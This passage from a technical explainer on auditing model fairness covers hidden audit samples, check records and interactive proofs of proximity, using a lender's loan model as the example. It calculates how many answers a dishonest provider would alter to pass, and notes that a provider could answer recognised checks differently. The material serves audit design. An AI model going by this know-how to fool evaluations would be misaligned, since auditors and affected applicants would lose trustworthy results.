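Hiding the sample increases $s$, but not always by much. Suppose the candidate set contains 10,000 people from each group, and the auditor secretly reads 1,476 answers from each. The lender could reduce the gap over the whole set from 0.12 to 0.05 by altering 700 answers, or 3.5% of the set, the same share as 104 out of 2,952. But the lender would then fail about half the time, because the gap in the sample could fall on either side of the limit. By a normal approximation, passing 95% of the time would take about 980 alterations, or 4.9%. With 20 check records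 that the lender cannot recognise, those extra alterations would raise the chance of detection from 51% to 63%.

Godinot and colleagues report larger gains from hiding the sample, often a doubling of the chance of detection. They calculated detection rates for a provider trying to hide half of its gap, using data on credit-card defaults, COMPAS and hate speech. With 50 check records, hiding the sample raised the chance of detection from 20% to 36% for the gap between men and women in the credit data, and from 68% to 90% for the gap by race in COMPAS. For hate speech, where the smaller group made up 8% of the records, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

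The doubling comes mostly from a cautious bound. Godinot and colleagues' theorem gives a number of alterations that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, but not the smallest such number. In all seven of their settings, the theorem's safety margin was larger than the permitted gap. They therefore assumed that the provider would remove its whole gap instead of half, which doubles the share of records whose answers it alters. A provider willing to accept a higher risk of failing would alter fewer answers and be harder to catch.

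The protocol assumes that a regulator can make the provider take part, but not that the provider answers honestly. The provider can still alter answers across the whole candidate set, and the audit does not measure how the provider treats people outside that set, so the check records are essential. An auditor would not need the protocol if they could get every answer through the public service without the provider recognising the queries.

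### Letting the provider do most of the evaluations

A provider can also help with an audit without the auditor having to trust the results it reports. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies proofs in which the provider claims a rate and the auditor verifies it. These proofs concern a property of the model itself, whereas the interactive proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues concern how a model compares with the best in its class.

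In the simplest version, the auditor sends the provider a random sample from the population, and the provider returns an answer for every record. The auditor checks that these answers support the claim, then itself evaluates the model on a few of the records, chosen at random. For an accuracy of $g$, the sample must contain on the order of $1/g^2$ records, but the auditor needs to evaluate the model on only on the order of $1/g$ of them. To make a claim wrong by $g$ look right, the provider has to misreport a share of the answers on the order of $g$, so checking a few times $1/g$ records at random will probably find a misreported answer.

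In the lender's case, the auditor can split a tolerance of 0.05 into 0.025 for sampling error and 0.025 for false reports. If the groups are sampled separately, the auditor then needs answers for about 14,000 applicants to reach 95% confidence, and checks 296 of them. At a tolerance of 0.01, the auditor needs about 351,000 applicants and 1,476 checks, whereas direct sampling would need 73,800 queries. The auditor has to choose which applicants to check after the lender has sent its answers.

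This saves little on yes/no loan decisions, which take almost no effort to read. It saves much more when people have to judge each output, for example whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. The provider's judges and the auditor's may then disagree about some replies. Couteau and colleagues give a version that tolerates this, as long as $g$ is more than twice the average size of the disagreement.

They also prove that no amount of interaction can reduce the number of population samples below the order of $1/g^2$, unless the rate is close to zero or one. With fewer samples, the auditor could not distinguish the real population from a slightly different one for which the claim is true. A dishonest provider could then behave exactly as an honest one would if that other population were the real one.

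An auditor can avoid this limit by using artificial records from a public generator. Since anyone can recreate a record from the random number that produced it, the auditor only has to generate the records it checks, which number on the order of $1/g$. The random numbers could come from a lottery drawn after the provider has fixed its model. The provider would then evaluate the model once on the resulting records, and any number of auditors could check its claims.

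The result would apply only to the generated population. If the generated and real populations differ by a total variation distance of 0.01, Couteau and colleagues' bound allows an error of up to 0.22 in the approval rate of a group that makes up 10% of the generated records.

These proofs protect the auditor against false claims about the model, but they assume that the auditor's checks reach the model that customers use. If the lender gives special answers to those checks, the answers will match its false report. The proofs also assume that the model stays fixed, so the lender needs a new certificate after every update.
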